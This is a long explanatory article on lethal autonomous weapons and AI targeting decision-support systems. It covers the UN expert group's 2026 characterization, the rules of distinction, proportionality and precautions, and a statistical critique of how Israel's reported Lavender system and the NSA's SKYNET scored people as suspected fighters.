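# Lethal Autonomous Weapons and AI Targeting Without Meaningful Human Oversight

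## Autonomous weapons, AI targeting software and the rules of attack

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks a target without intervention by a human operator. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, or estimates the effects of a strike, for the people who formally decide whether to attack. Armed forces use both. Most of the public evidence about AI in targeting concerns decision support, chiefly in Gaza since October 2023 and in the 2026 war on Iran, while diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

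The worry about autonomous weapons and AI targeting software is much the same, that people may die because of a computer output nobody properly examined. Supporters reply that tired analysts also pick wrong targets and that better data can spare civilians. Judging either claim requires knowing what an attack consists of.

### The steps of an attack

Suppose a drone over a contested town films a covered truck, and an armed force suspects the truck carries rockets. The force's staff have to find the truck, identify it, check the identification, estimate the harm to civilians, approve the attack, strike, and assess the result. Armed forces divide and name these steps differently, and a failed check can send the staff back to the first step.

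Finding the truck means sifting through a lot of material in which nothing happens. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool for this, MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir. It pools data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Its machine-learning models (programs that learn patterns from examples) then pick out vehicles, buildings and changes in terrain. Palantir claims that users can also set alerts, for instance for when a certain kind of vehicle stops at a known launch site.

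The force then has to identify the vehicle. Recognition software compares its shape or heat pattern with examples and returns the likelihood of a match. Face recognition works the same way when the target is a person. Andersin (2025) explains in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* that a face-matching program gives a probability, never a plain yes or no, and its users choose the threshold above which they treat the result as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, meaning people or objects wrongly marked, but the software then misses more of those the force is looking for.

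A useful check on a target's identification draws on evidence that does not depend on it, such as a second camera, an intercepted call, or a map of schools and hospitals. If the target is a truck, analysts also need to know that it is still the same truck and that nobody has unloaded it. Software can fetch and combine such records quickly, but it can also present the same mistake twice if two of the records come from one faulty report.

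The truck is beside a bakery, so before the strike, staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian objects. Software can model the blast of a particular bomb and estimate how many people are within its reach. A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, weighs that forecast against the value of destroying the rockets and approves or refuses the strike.

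Software also helps plan and schedule strikes. Andersin cites a Bloomberg report on an Israeli system called Fire Factory, which calculates munition loads, assigns thousands of approved targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a timetable. Other programs can compare images from before and after a strike to show whether a vehicle burned, but they are much worse at showing who was inside a building.

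Software can thus do part of the work at every step. According to Wood and colleagues, decision-support systems date from the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees. Newer ones learn from large amounts of data. Wood and colleagues place them within the "OODA loop", the American colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The software mostly helps with observing and orienting, but it can also rank the options for a decision.

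### Where decision support ends and an autonomous weapon begins

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who chooses the specific target. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the morning session of a meeting in Geneva on 31 August 2026, Italy described an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in all three critical functions (identifying, selecting and engaging targets). France likewise excluded weapons for which a person does the targeting and the machine automates only another part of the attack.

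A drone programmed to circle for six hours and attack any rocket truck it detects is an autonomous weapon in this sense, because the officer who launched it chose only the type of target and left the drone to select the truck. A missile that steers itself towards a truck an officer has chosen does not qualify, however advanced its guidance.

Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one kind of military AI does not automatically apply to another. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bakery van for a rocket truck attacks the van, whereas if decision-support software makes the same mistake, the attack can be prevented if somebody notices. This safeguard depends on somebody being in a position to notice the mistake, which a formal approval does not prove.

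Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, shows why. In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call reported, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that the military used Lavender to identify Palestinians who might have links to Hamas and other armed groups. In the process that Andersin reconstructs, intelligence analysts review the system's recommendations and send some to a commander. The Israeli military has said publicly that the recommendations draw on several kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and human sources, and that the commander makes the final decision. On paper, then, at least two people assess a recommendation before an attack.

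The same magazines reported at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks of the war, or about 880 a day if they arrived evenly. An analyst who spends half an hour on each name can review sixteen in an eight-hour shift, so a day's list would require 55 analysts. At five minutes a name, it would require about nine. These staffing figures are only an illustration, because not every recommendation led to a strike and Andersin warns that the reporting on Lavender is limited and hard to verify. The organisation chart and the commander's signature would be the same in both cases, but in five minutes an analyst can probably read little more than what the software has put on the screen, so a commander who trusts that review is in effect trusting the software.

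### Human control, in and out of the loop

Discussions of these systems usually classify them by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the system waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", it attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody approves or supervises individual attacks after activation.

The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position but not what the person can do there. The Lavender analyst is in the loop whether he spends half an hour or five minutes on each name. A supervisor on the loop may have a working stop button but only two seconds to use it. That can be tolerable for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, which has to act fast, but two seconds of supervision is worth very little when the target is a truck beside a bakery. Czechia asked at the Geneva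 meeting that the definition of autonomous weapons not automatically include such missile defences.

Campaigners and many governments therefore ask for *meaningful human control*, or control by people who have the information, time and authority to judge an attack and stop it. Its exact meaning is disputed. US policy, in Directive 3000.09, instead refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Cameroon's delegate argued for a demanding standard in the afternoon session of 31 August, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate said that designing and programming a system does not establish meaningful control at the moment when the system uses force.

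People have to control an autonomous weapon largely through limits set in advance. The most concrete public list of these limits is in the *Rolling text* (2025), a December negotiating draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). Under that draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, including by learning during use. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to disable itself. The draft also calls for a responsible chain of command, displays that operators can understand, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

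For the circling drone, such limits might mean one hour instead of six, a stretch of road with no houses, one attack, and a radio link for calling it back. Each restriction makes it more likely that what the officer knew at launch is still true when the drone fires.

Governments have not agreed on how much human control they owe one another. The group's final report, from September 2026, requires "control and human judgement". Türkiye put on record its understanding that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not demand constant, direct control in every phase of use. In the preparatory talks transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that human control is important and that each state should choose its forms. A government that holds this view can endorse human control in principle while leaving outsiders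 no common standard for judging its practice.

### The characterization of 4 September 2026

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. On 4 September 2026 it adopted by consensus a working "characterization" of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group avoided the word "definition" because the text is meant as a starting point. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that in November states agreed to open a path towards an international agreement.

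Paragraph 25 of the group's report describes such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

A weapon stays within the characterization if people have set only the range of potential targets or their characteristics, but falls outside it if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained before the adoption that this last phrase covers a grouping that the personnel have themselves identified, such as a particular formation, but not a category within which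 the system picks. An officer who sends drones against the five trucks now parked at a named depot has determined a specific group, while one who sends them against "rocket trucks in this district" has not.

Ireland pointed out on 31 August that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. The five trucks may have left the depot by evening, and five others may have replaced them.

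The words "capable of" also broaden the characterization. According to the Chair, they apply to everything that follows them, regardless of a system's design purpose or main function. The group considered wording based on purpose or main function and did not adopt it. Calling a weapon a surveillance drone therefore does not exclude it from the characterization if it can find and kill people unaided, and neither does using it only against radars.

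"Operating together" is the more troublesome phrase. Earlier drafts spoke of *functionally integrated* components, but the United States objected to the term. The Chair replaced it with wording that he said was simpler and meant the same thing. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. The old wording suggested that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station would fall outside the system, for example, because a missile battery can fire without its data. Components can "operate together" far more loosely. A networked system has no fixed boundary, because one sensor may spot a target, an analytical program may process the data, and the nearest launcher may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next.

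Targeting software may count as part of an autonomous weapon, depending on whether a person chooses the target. Australia told the United Nations meeting, while the older wording was still under discussion, that the text was not intended to cover decision-support systems that provide information to an autonomous weapon. If software suggests the truck, an officer chooses it and a drone then attacks it, the system does not seem to be an autonomous weapon, because of the exclusion for specific targets. If the software sends the truck's coordinates straight to a drone that attacks without anyone's decision, it is hard to see how the definition could exclude the software, despite Australia's understanding of the text.

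Equipment with an approval step that its owner can switch off is difficult to classify. Its ability to run without approval is a reason to include it, but when the step is on, an officer chooses each specific target, which is a reason to leave it out. The Chair's statement of 4 September that the parts of the paragraph form a single package does not resolve this.

The answer affects what states must review before using it in war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, obliges its parties to review whether the law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. Sari warns in EJIL: Talk! that states might have to treat sensors and analytical programs as parts of a weapon, and review them, merely because they *may* supply information for an attack by an autonomous weapon. Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended this.

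### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The people who use the software must obey the same rules of attack, however it is classified. The standard text of these rules is in Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but the core of the three duties below binds all states as customary law.

*Distinction*, set out in Article 48, is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and it bans indiscriminate attacks. Under Article 52, an object such as a building or vehicle is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt about whether a place that normally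 serves civilians, such as a house or school, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

Whether an object is a lawful target can change quickly. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers. It could be a lawful target while the soldiers use it, but it is a protected civilian object once it goes back to carrying only civilians, and it looks exactly the same from the air. For this reason, the ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

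*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose the truck does hold a few short-range rockets, and forty people are queuing at the bakery. Destroying the rockets would bring some advantage, but very probably not enough to justify killing the people in the queue. The same strike on an empty road would raise no such problem. The treaty sets no ratio or maximum number of deaths. Lawyers judge the commander on the information reasonably available beforehand, not on how the strike turned out.

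*Precautions* are the practical steps that Article 57 requires of those who plan and decide on attacks. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. If the bakery closes at eight and the truck will stay where it is, the commander should wait until the queue has gone home. If there is time to get a fresh drone image that would show whether the rockets are still on board, somebody has to look at it before the strike.

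## How software scores people as suspected fighters

Cameras can detect a rocket truck by its shape and heat pattern, but a member of an armed group who is at home in ordinary clothes looks like his neighbours. To find him, an armed force depends on indirect evidence, such as whom he phones and where he sleeps. Software can compare this evidence for a whole population much faster than analysts can.

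An intelligence service usually starts by collecting data on everyone in an area. Its programmers turn the data into *features*, which are measurable facts such as how many calls a person makes at night. Analysts supply examples of people they believe to be fighters, each tagged with the *label* "fighter". A model then measures how closely everybody else resembles the examples and gives each person a *suspect score*. Officers choose a threshold, and the software lists the people who score above it.

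An Israeli officer described these steps at a Tel Aviv University conference in February 2023, eight months before the war in Gaza. Colonel Yoav, whose surname the military withheld, headed the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. According to The Jerusalem Post, Yoav said the unit takes "original subgroups", works out their circle of personal connections, calculates features, ranks the results and sets thresholds. Feedback from intelligence officers then improves the algorithm. Yoav said digital methods had helped produce 200 new targets in ten days of fighting in May 2021, work that had at times taken almost a year.

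### From surveillance to features

Israel has an unusual amount of data on Gaza. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) list satellite images, phone locations, camera footage, the content and metadata of communications, payments, and records of family relations. The journalist Yuval Abraham based *Lavender* (2024), a report for +972 and Local Call, on interviews with six officers who had worked with AI targeting tools during the war. The report says the Lavender system analyses information on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.

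An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, texts and voice messages, and can then cross-check the results with its own targeting systems. The officer did not specify which systems, so a direct link to Lavender remains unproven. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), which reports the officer's account, also cites internal company data showing that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as in the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military.

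Before a model can use data about people, somebody has to turn it into features. The best public guide to these features is a 2021 book that Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, wrote under a pen name. Sariel describes a "target machine" that Human Rights Watch (2024) considers very similar to Lavender, although he never names the system. His examples of suspicious features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Sariel writes that people choose the features at first, and over time the machine finds others by itself. A full set could include hundreds or thousands of features.

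A taxi driver in Gaza City who has nothing to do with any armed group might give his number to hundreds of strangers, cross the city at odd hours, belong to several neighbourhood chat groups, and keep replacing his second-hand phones because they break. Several of these innocent facts would raise his score on Sariel's list.

War also changes what a feature means. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered all residents of northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. After that, a change of address revealed almost nothing about a person, because most people in the north were moving. A model trained on peacetime behaviour would still score people as more suspicious for moving unless its developers corrected for this. Nobody outside the military knows whether Lavender uses that feature or, if it does, whether its developers made the correction.

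### Why reliable labels are scarce

Armed groups do not publish membership lists. An analyst can be confident about a commander who appears in propaganda videos, or a man soldiers captured with a weapon, but such cases are few and not typical. During the war, the army wanted Lavender to find junior Hamas operatives, but one of Abraham's sources, a senior officer he calls B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war and did not know who they were.

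Labels for civilians are even harder to get, because a man who isn't on the list of known fighters may be a civilian or a fighter nobody has noticed. Programmers have a method for this, *positive-unlabelled learning*, which trains a model on some confirmed positive cases and many people whose status is unknown.

Suppose 100 adults in a town are in a chat group with a known commander and change phones often. The army has identified five of them as fighters. If the programmers treat the other 95 as civilians, the model will estimate that 5 percent of people with this pattern are fighters, which is too low if the army has missed any. If the army has identified only one in five fighters, and fighters with this pattern are no easier to identify than others, about 25 of the 100 are fighters. If it has identified only one in ten, about 50 are.

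In general, under that assumption,

P(fighter | features) = P(labelled | features) ÷ c

where *c* is the share of all fighters whom the army has already labelled. Intercepted calls cannot supply *c*, because it depends on how many fighters the army has not found. The same records therefore support an estimate of 25 percent or 50 percent for the same people. Dividing everybody's figure by the same *c* does leave their order unchanged, so a model can be quite good at ranking people while its developers have little idea how likely any one of them is to be a fighter.

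The assumption about who gets labelled is doubtful too. If Israel mostly knew senior operatives, its labelled examples were probably people with many contacts and careful phone habits. A junior gunman's data may look nothing like theirs, while the data of a commander's brother or driver might.

Accounts differ on whether Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch inferred that it does from Colonel Yoav's presentation, and cautiously concluded that the tool he presented was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. Woodcock and Rehak also describe this method. An article published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point instead describes Lavender as supervised learning, where every training example has a label. That would mean somebody had also labelled a set of confirmed civilians. The first account seems better supported because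 it rests on material from the unit that built such tools, but the Israeli military has not published the design.

The model depends on what its developers meant by "fighter", whichever method they chose. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, who rescue people and put out fires. The source did not regard them as militants.

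Israel may define Hamas membership differently, but the source's technical objection holds even if the ministry's staff are legitimate targets. A rescue worker probably telephones police stations and hospitals and drives towards explosions. If the examples of fighters include rescue workers, the model will raise the scores of others with similar habits, such as an ambulance dispatcher or our taxi driver, who often takes the injured to hospital. Human Rights Watch warns that labels based on broad official definitions would also skew a targeting model. In the West Bank, the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups". Human Rights Watch does not claim to have found labels based on such definitions in Lavender.

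### What the score means and who moves the threshold

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gives almost every person in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Woodcock instead describes the number as the probability of membership in "or closeness to" a militant group. The difference matters because a fighter's mother is very close to a militant group without being a member of it. A score of 74 may also mean only that a person resembles the examples more than someone with a 73 does, not that there is a 74 percent chance of anything.

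The threshold determines which people in this ranking go on the list. Suppose that in one district 400 people score at least 90, 1,100 score at least 80 and 3,000 score at least 70. The taxi driver has 74. If an officer lowers the threshold from 80 to 70, he and 1,899 others are added to the list, even though his score has not changed and nobody has intercepted a new call or seen him with a weapon. The people added also have the lowest scores on the list, so by the model's measure they resemble known fighters the least.

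B. told Abraham that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept shouting for more targets. B. also said that when officers broadened the definition of a Hamas operative, the machine began to flag civil defence personnel and police officers, who "don't really endanger soldiers".

Four of the six sources gave the total of 37,000 names, about one resident in 62, and said that most of the people marked were junior. B. called it the number "at its peak" and said the total changed all the time, depending on where officers set the threshold. The same intelligence would have produced a larger or smaller total with a different threshold, so the figure reflects that choice as much as a discovery about Hamas. The military told +972 and Local Call that no such kill list existed.

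The army needed a long list because it had changed its policy. In earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, it reserved the term "human target" for senior operatives whom it was prepared to kill in their homes. There were a few dozen of them, and officers built a case against each one by hand. After 7 October the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank, and officers could not build tens of thousands of cases by hand.

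Politicians also pressed for more targets. In the opinion piece *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth on a cabinet discussion about 48 hours into the war. According to the report, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel argues that AI helped close this gap. The exchange does not show that anyone lowered Lavender's threshold in response, but it fits B.'s description of pressure further down the chain of command.

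About two weeks into the war, the sources said, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's list without examining the underlying intelligence, after a manual check of several hundred names had put its accuracy at 90 percent. The officers disagree about what followed. One, E., said the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two, then stopped to save munitions. Another said that a few weeks into the war, officers were putting everyone Lavender had marked into the software that tracks when people come home. If E. is right, the mass strikes were ending at about the time the army gave this approval. Lavender marked 37,000 people, but nobody has published how many of them the air force attacked.

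### How one wrong record puts a person on the list

A wrong training label affects more people than other errors do. If analysts mistakenly tag a rescue worker as a fighter, training the model on that example slightly raises the scores of people across Gaza who behave like him. Correcting his file later does not lower their scores, and the developers would have to retrain the model without his data.

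A mix-up over a shared name harms one person. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged residents who had the same name and nickname as an operative. Suppose the taxi driver has the same name as a squad leader in the next district, and the software adds some of the squad leader's contacts to the driver's file. The model may then calculate the right score for the file it was given, but that file combines data from two men.

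Phones cause a similar mix-up, and B. said they were behind most of Lavender's mistakes. A militant gives his phone to his son, his older brother or a stranger, and the system goes on treating whoever carries it as the militant. Human Rights Watch warns that a phone is an unreliable stand-in for a person because people in a war zone often change numbers and devices. If the taxi driver buys the militant's phone, its call history, chat groups and past locations will all point to a militant. An analyst may think these three features confirm one another, even though they all came from the same handset.

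Misread documents and incorrect translations can also lead to mistakes. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press about a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals", which was the only incriminating evidence in several people's files. It turned out to be an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 high school students from one area of Gaza. The officer noticed the mistake but worried that colleagues under pressure to find targets might not. A suspect's profile also shows whom he called and when, but an analyst has to take an extra step to hear the call or see a translated transcript. The military told Mednick and colleagues that a person who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, but one officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations into Hebrew.

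No later step corrects such errors automatically. The model uses only the data in the file, and the threshold is applied only to the resulting score, so someone has to look for evidence outside the file. Abraham's sources said that for junior targets, the only required check was whether the person was male. That check would not detect the error if a man had passed his phone to his son, though it would if he had passed it to his wife.

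Officers' feedback can reinforce the software's errors. One step Colonel Yoav described was using this feedback to improve the algorithm. If an officer accepts the taxi driver as a militant without investigating, and the developers treat that acceptance as confirmation, he becomes another example of a fighter for the algorithm to learn from. It is not publicly known whether Lavender's developers used feedback this way.

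### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this description. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, which had also published the officers' testimony, the IDF denied using artificial intelligence to identify members of armed groups or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel has also likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet.

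The IDF (2024) published a longer account that June and last updated it on 19 October 2026. It now calls Lavender "a general-purpose database" that helps analysts connect data about operatives in Gaza. The military says that analysts have already assessed and categorised the intelligence in it, and that a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole basis for identifying him as a target. An authorised intelligence officer also has to approve each identification before it passes from the analyst to the commander. The account does not mention scores or thresholds.

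The IDF and the officers agree that Lavender exists, that it combines several sources of intelligence about suspected members of armed groups, and that analysts use it while identifying people to attack. The officers do not dispute that a human formally approved each strike. The IDF also holds that any member of Hamas's military wing is a lawful target. UPI (2024) therefore found it unclear what the military's distinction means, because a database of alleged Hamas members would in effect be a list of potential targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

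They dispute whether the software predicts membership and whether analysts really checked its output. Calling Lavender a database does little to settle the first question, since a database can hold calculated scores. Colonel Yoav's lecture is harder for the military to explain. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him describing a system that "knows how to locate dangerous people" within seconds, working from a list of people previously incriminated. That is a prediction in any ordinary sense. The IDF could reply that Yoav was speaking of a different tool, or that ranking people for an analyst does not count as identifying them, but it does not address the lecture in either of its statements.

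The IDF mainly describes the checks its rules require, while the officers describe what they did under pressure, so both accounts could be accurate. The officers' account is harder to verify because only a few journalists know who they are, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not confirm what they said. For the documentary *NAZA*, Abraham and Szor (2026) interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. The film adds testimony but does not independently confirm the earlier accounts, because Abraham also conducted the earlier investigation and had already published some of these testimonies. The evidence that Israel built software to score people by their resemblance to known militants thus comes partly from the military itself, but the evidence of how officers used it in October 2023 still comes largely from anonymous sources.

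### Language models trained on intercepted conversations

Lavender's users say it assigns each person a number, while a newer project would let officers ask questions about a person. In March 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was building a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, from intercepted Palestinian conversations. One source quoted in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* put the training material at 100 billion words of Arabic. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed it.

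The project's lead, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, said in a public lecture that when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, his colleagues imagined AI agents that would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and "predict who the next terrorist will be". They were delayed because OpenAI refused the unit direct access to its model and because existing models handled formal written Arabic much better than the spoken dialects. The unit therefore needed huge quantities of ordinary speech. A security source said that a call asking someone to come outside because a friend is waiting by the school has no intelligence value but is "gold" for training.

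The army already uses smaller language models, chiefly in the West Bank and for arrests, not air strikes. They transcribe, translate and search conversations. Two sources said they also help the army find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another source described a model that picks out people whose words suggest "troublemaking", and said the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones during a raid. Here too, demand can determine how many people are listed. The source said a division commander sometimes "wants 100 arrests per month". The IDF declined to answer specific questions and said that professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure that the intelligence is as accurate as possible.

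A conversational model would make some of the errors described above easier to find and others harder. An officer could ask it whether the taxi driver and the squad leader have ever met, and a good answer might reveal that two different men share one name. But such models also invent things. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, some of whose employees worked on the project as reservists, told the magazine that the answers often make no sense. An investigator could later look up Lavender's numerical threshold. If an officer instead asked a chatbot whether a man was dangerous, the investigator would need the exact question, the answer and the intercepted calls behind it, any of which might not have been kept.

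## How many civilians end up on a suspect list

A suspect list can consist mostly of civilians even if the software rarely marks a civilian by mistake. Fighters are a small share (the *base rate*) of almost any population that an army screens. If the base rate is low, a small error rate among civilians can put more of them on the list than there are fighters in the population.

### A small error rate in a large population

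Let *p* be the base rate, *s* the share of fighters the software catches, and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly marks, each of whom is a false positive. The *precision* of the list is the share of people on it who really are fighters:

precision = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The top of the fraction represents the fighters on the list and the bottom represents everybody on it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army screens 1,000,000 people, 3 percent of them are fighters, and the software flags 90 percent of those fighters. The list then includes 27,000 of the 30,000 fighters, and the number of civilians on it depends on *f*.

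| Civilians wrongly marked (f) | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 percent | 27,000 | 970 | about 97 percent |
| 1 percent | 27,000 | 9,700 | about 74 percent |
| 5 percent | 27,000 | 48,500 | about 36 percent |

In the last row, the software correctly clears 95 of every 100 civilians, but almost two-thirds of the people on the list are still civilians.

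Suppose the army uses the software with the 1 percent error rate in another region of a million people, where only 0.3 percent are fighters. The new list has 2,700 fighters and 9,970 civilians, so its precision is about 21 percent, even though the software is the same. A test in a stronghold of the armed group would therefore greatly overstate the software's precision elsewhere.

Lowering the threshold raises both *s* and *f*. IEMed (2025) points out that the threshold a military sets for identifying a target affects how well its whole campaign distinguishes fighters from civilians.

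A second check can remove many of the civilians from the list if it uses different evidence. Suppose analysts review the list with 9,700 civilians, correctly remove 80 percent of them, and mistakenly remove 5 percent of the fighters. That leaves 25,650 fighters and 1,940 civilians, a precision of about 93 percent. If the analysts only reread the file used to produce the score, they will probably remove far fewer civilians.

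### What Lavender's "90 percent accuracy" could mean

According to Abraham's sources, Israeli intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of the people Lavender had marked as targets. The staff found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases, so the figure is most likely its precision. In that case, Lavender wrongly listed about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list. Abraham also interprets the figure this way, and Common Dreams repeated his statement that 10 percent of the targets were not in Hamas's military wing.

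But in machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of all the software's classifications that are correct, including those that clear civilians. By that measure, a program that marked nobody would be 97 percent accurate in the population above, because 97 percent of the people in it are civilians.

The 90 percent could also be *s*, the share of fighters that Lavender caught. The number of civilians on the list would then depend on how many fighters there were in Gaza. If there were 25,000, Lavender would have caught 22,500, and the other 14,500 people on the list would be civilians. If there were 40,000, it would have caught 36,000, and only 1,000 people on the list would be civilians. Neither of these other meanings gives the number of mistakes without more data.

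Even if the 90 percent figure is precision, its meaning depends on what the checkers counted as correct. The sources spoke of affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing, but Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, described the figure as accuracy in identifying militants. Suppose the staff checked 300 people and found that 270 were affiliated with Hamas, but 45 of those were police officers or rescue workers with no military role. Then only 225 of the 300, or 75 percent, would be fighters. At that rate, the list of 37,000 would include 9,250 people who were not fighters.

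The size of the sample is a smaller problem. For a sample of 300 people, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, which puts the number of people wrongly listed between about 2,400 and 5,000. This margin accounts for chance in who was sampled but not for mistakes by the checkers, and the evidence they used is not publicly known. If they relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they would have confirmed the same mix-ups over second-hand phones.

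The staff also sampled the list at only one threshold, while officers kept changing the threshold. Suppose the staff had checked a list of 20,000 people and found that 90 percent were fighters. If officers then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, of whom 60 percent were fighters, the longer list would include 8,800 civilians. Only 76 percent of the people on it would be fighters, though the army could still quote the earlier figure of 90 percent.

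One source told Abraham that officers treated mistakes "statistically", knowing the machine was fine on average even if they did not know whether it was right about a particular person. That reasoning can justify using the software to decide whom to investigate first. It is a much weaker reason to kill a particular man, since the people just above the threshold are probably more likely to be civilians than the average person on the list.

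Some people thought 90 percent accuracy was impressive. A commentator in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* had a strong sense that American forces in Iraq, Afghanistan and Yemen had been wrong considerably more often. That may well be true, but the commentator gave no data, and a fair comparison would need the same definition of a fighter and the same method of checking. The Israeli military said in a statement carried by the NZ Herald that its tools make the process more accurate by compiling information more effectively, and that "if anything" they had reduced collateral damage.

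A strike may also miss the listed person even when the list is correct. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates deciding who may legally be attacked from classifying a particular person and from identifying and locating him. False positives can arise at each stage. If 90 percent of the people on a list are fighters, and the army has the right location for 90 percent of them, only about 81 of 100 strikes will be aimed at a listed fighter's actual location.

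### SKYNET and the seven couriers

Neither *s* nor *f* is publicly known for Lavender, but slides that Edward Snowden leaked give estimates of both for SKYNET, an older program. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, developed SKYNET to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The Intercept (2015) published the slides, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), which are dated 5 June 2012.

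The analysts had seven pairs of phone and SIM-card numbers belonging to known couriers. Among about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan, they wanted to find people who used their phones in similar ways. They computed 80 features from metadata, which records calls and locations but not what people say. Another NSA presentation from 2012 lists behaviour that interested the agency, such as swapping SIM cards often, only receiving calls, and making overnight trips.

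To test the software, the analysts left out one courier at a time, trained a model on the other six, and checked whether it could identify the missing one. For comparison, they used 100,000 random Pakistani phone identifiers and assumed that none belonged to a courier. Their first model measured how close each phone's data was to the average courier's. At a threshold that identified half of the couriers, it also flagged at least 20 percent of the random phones.

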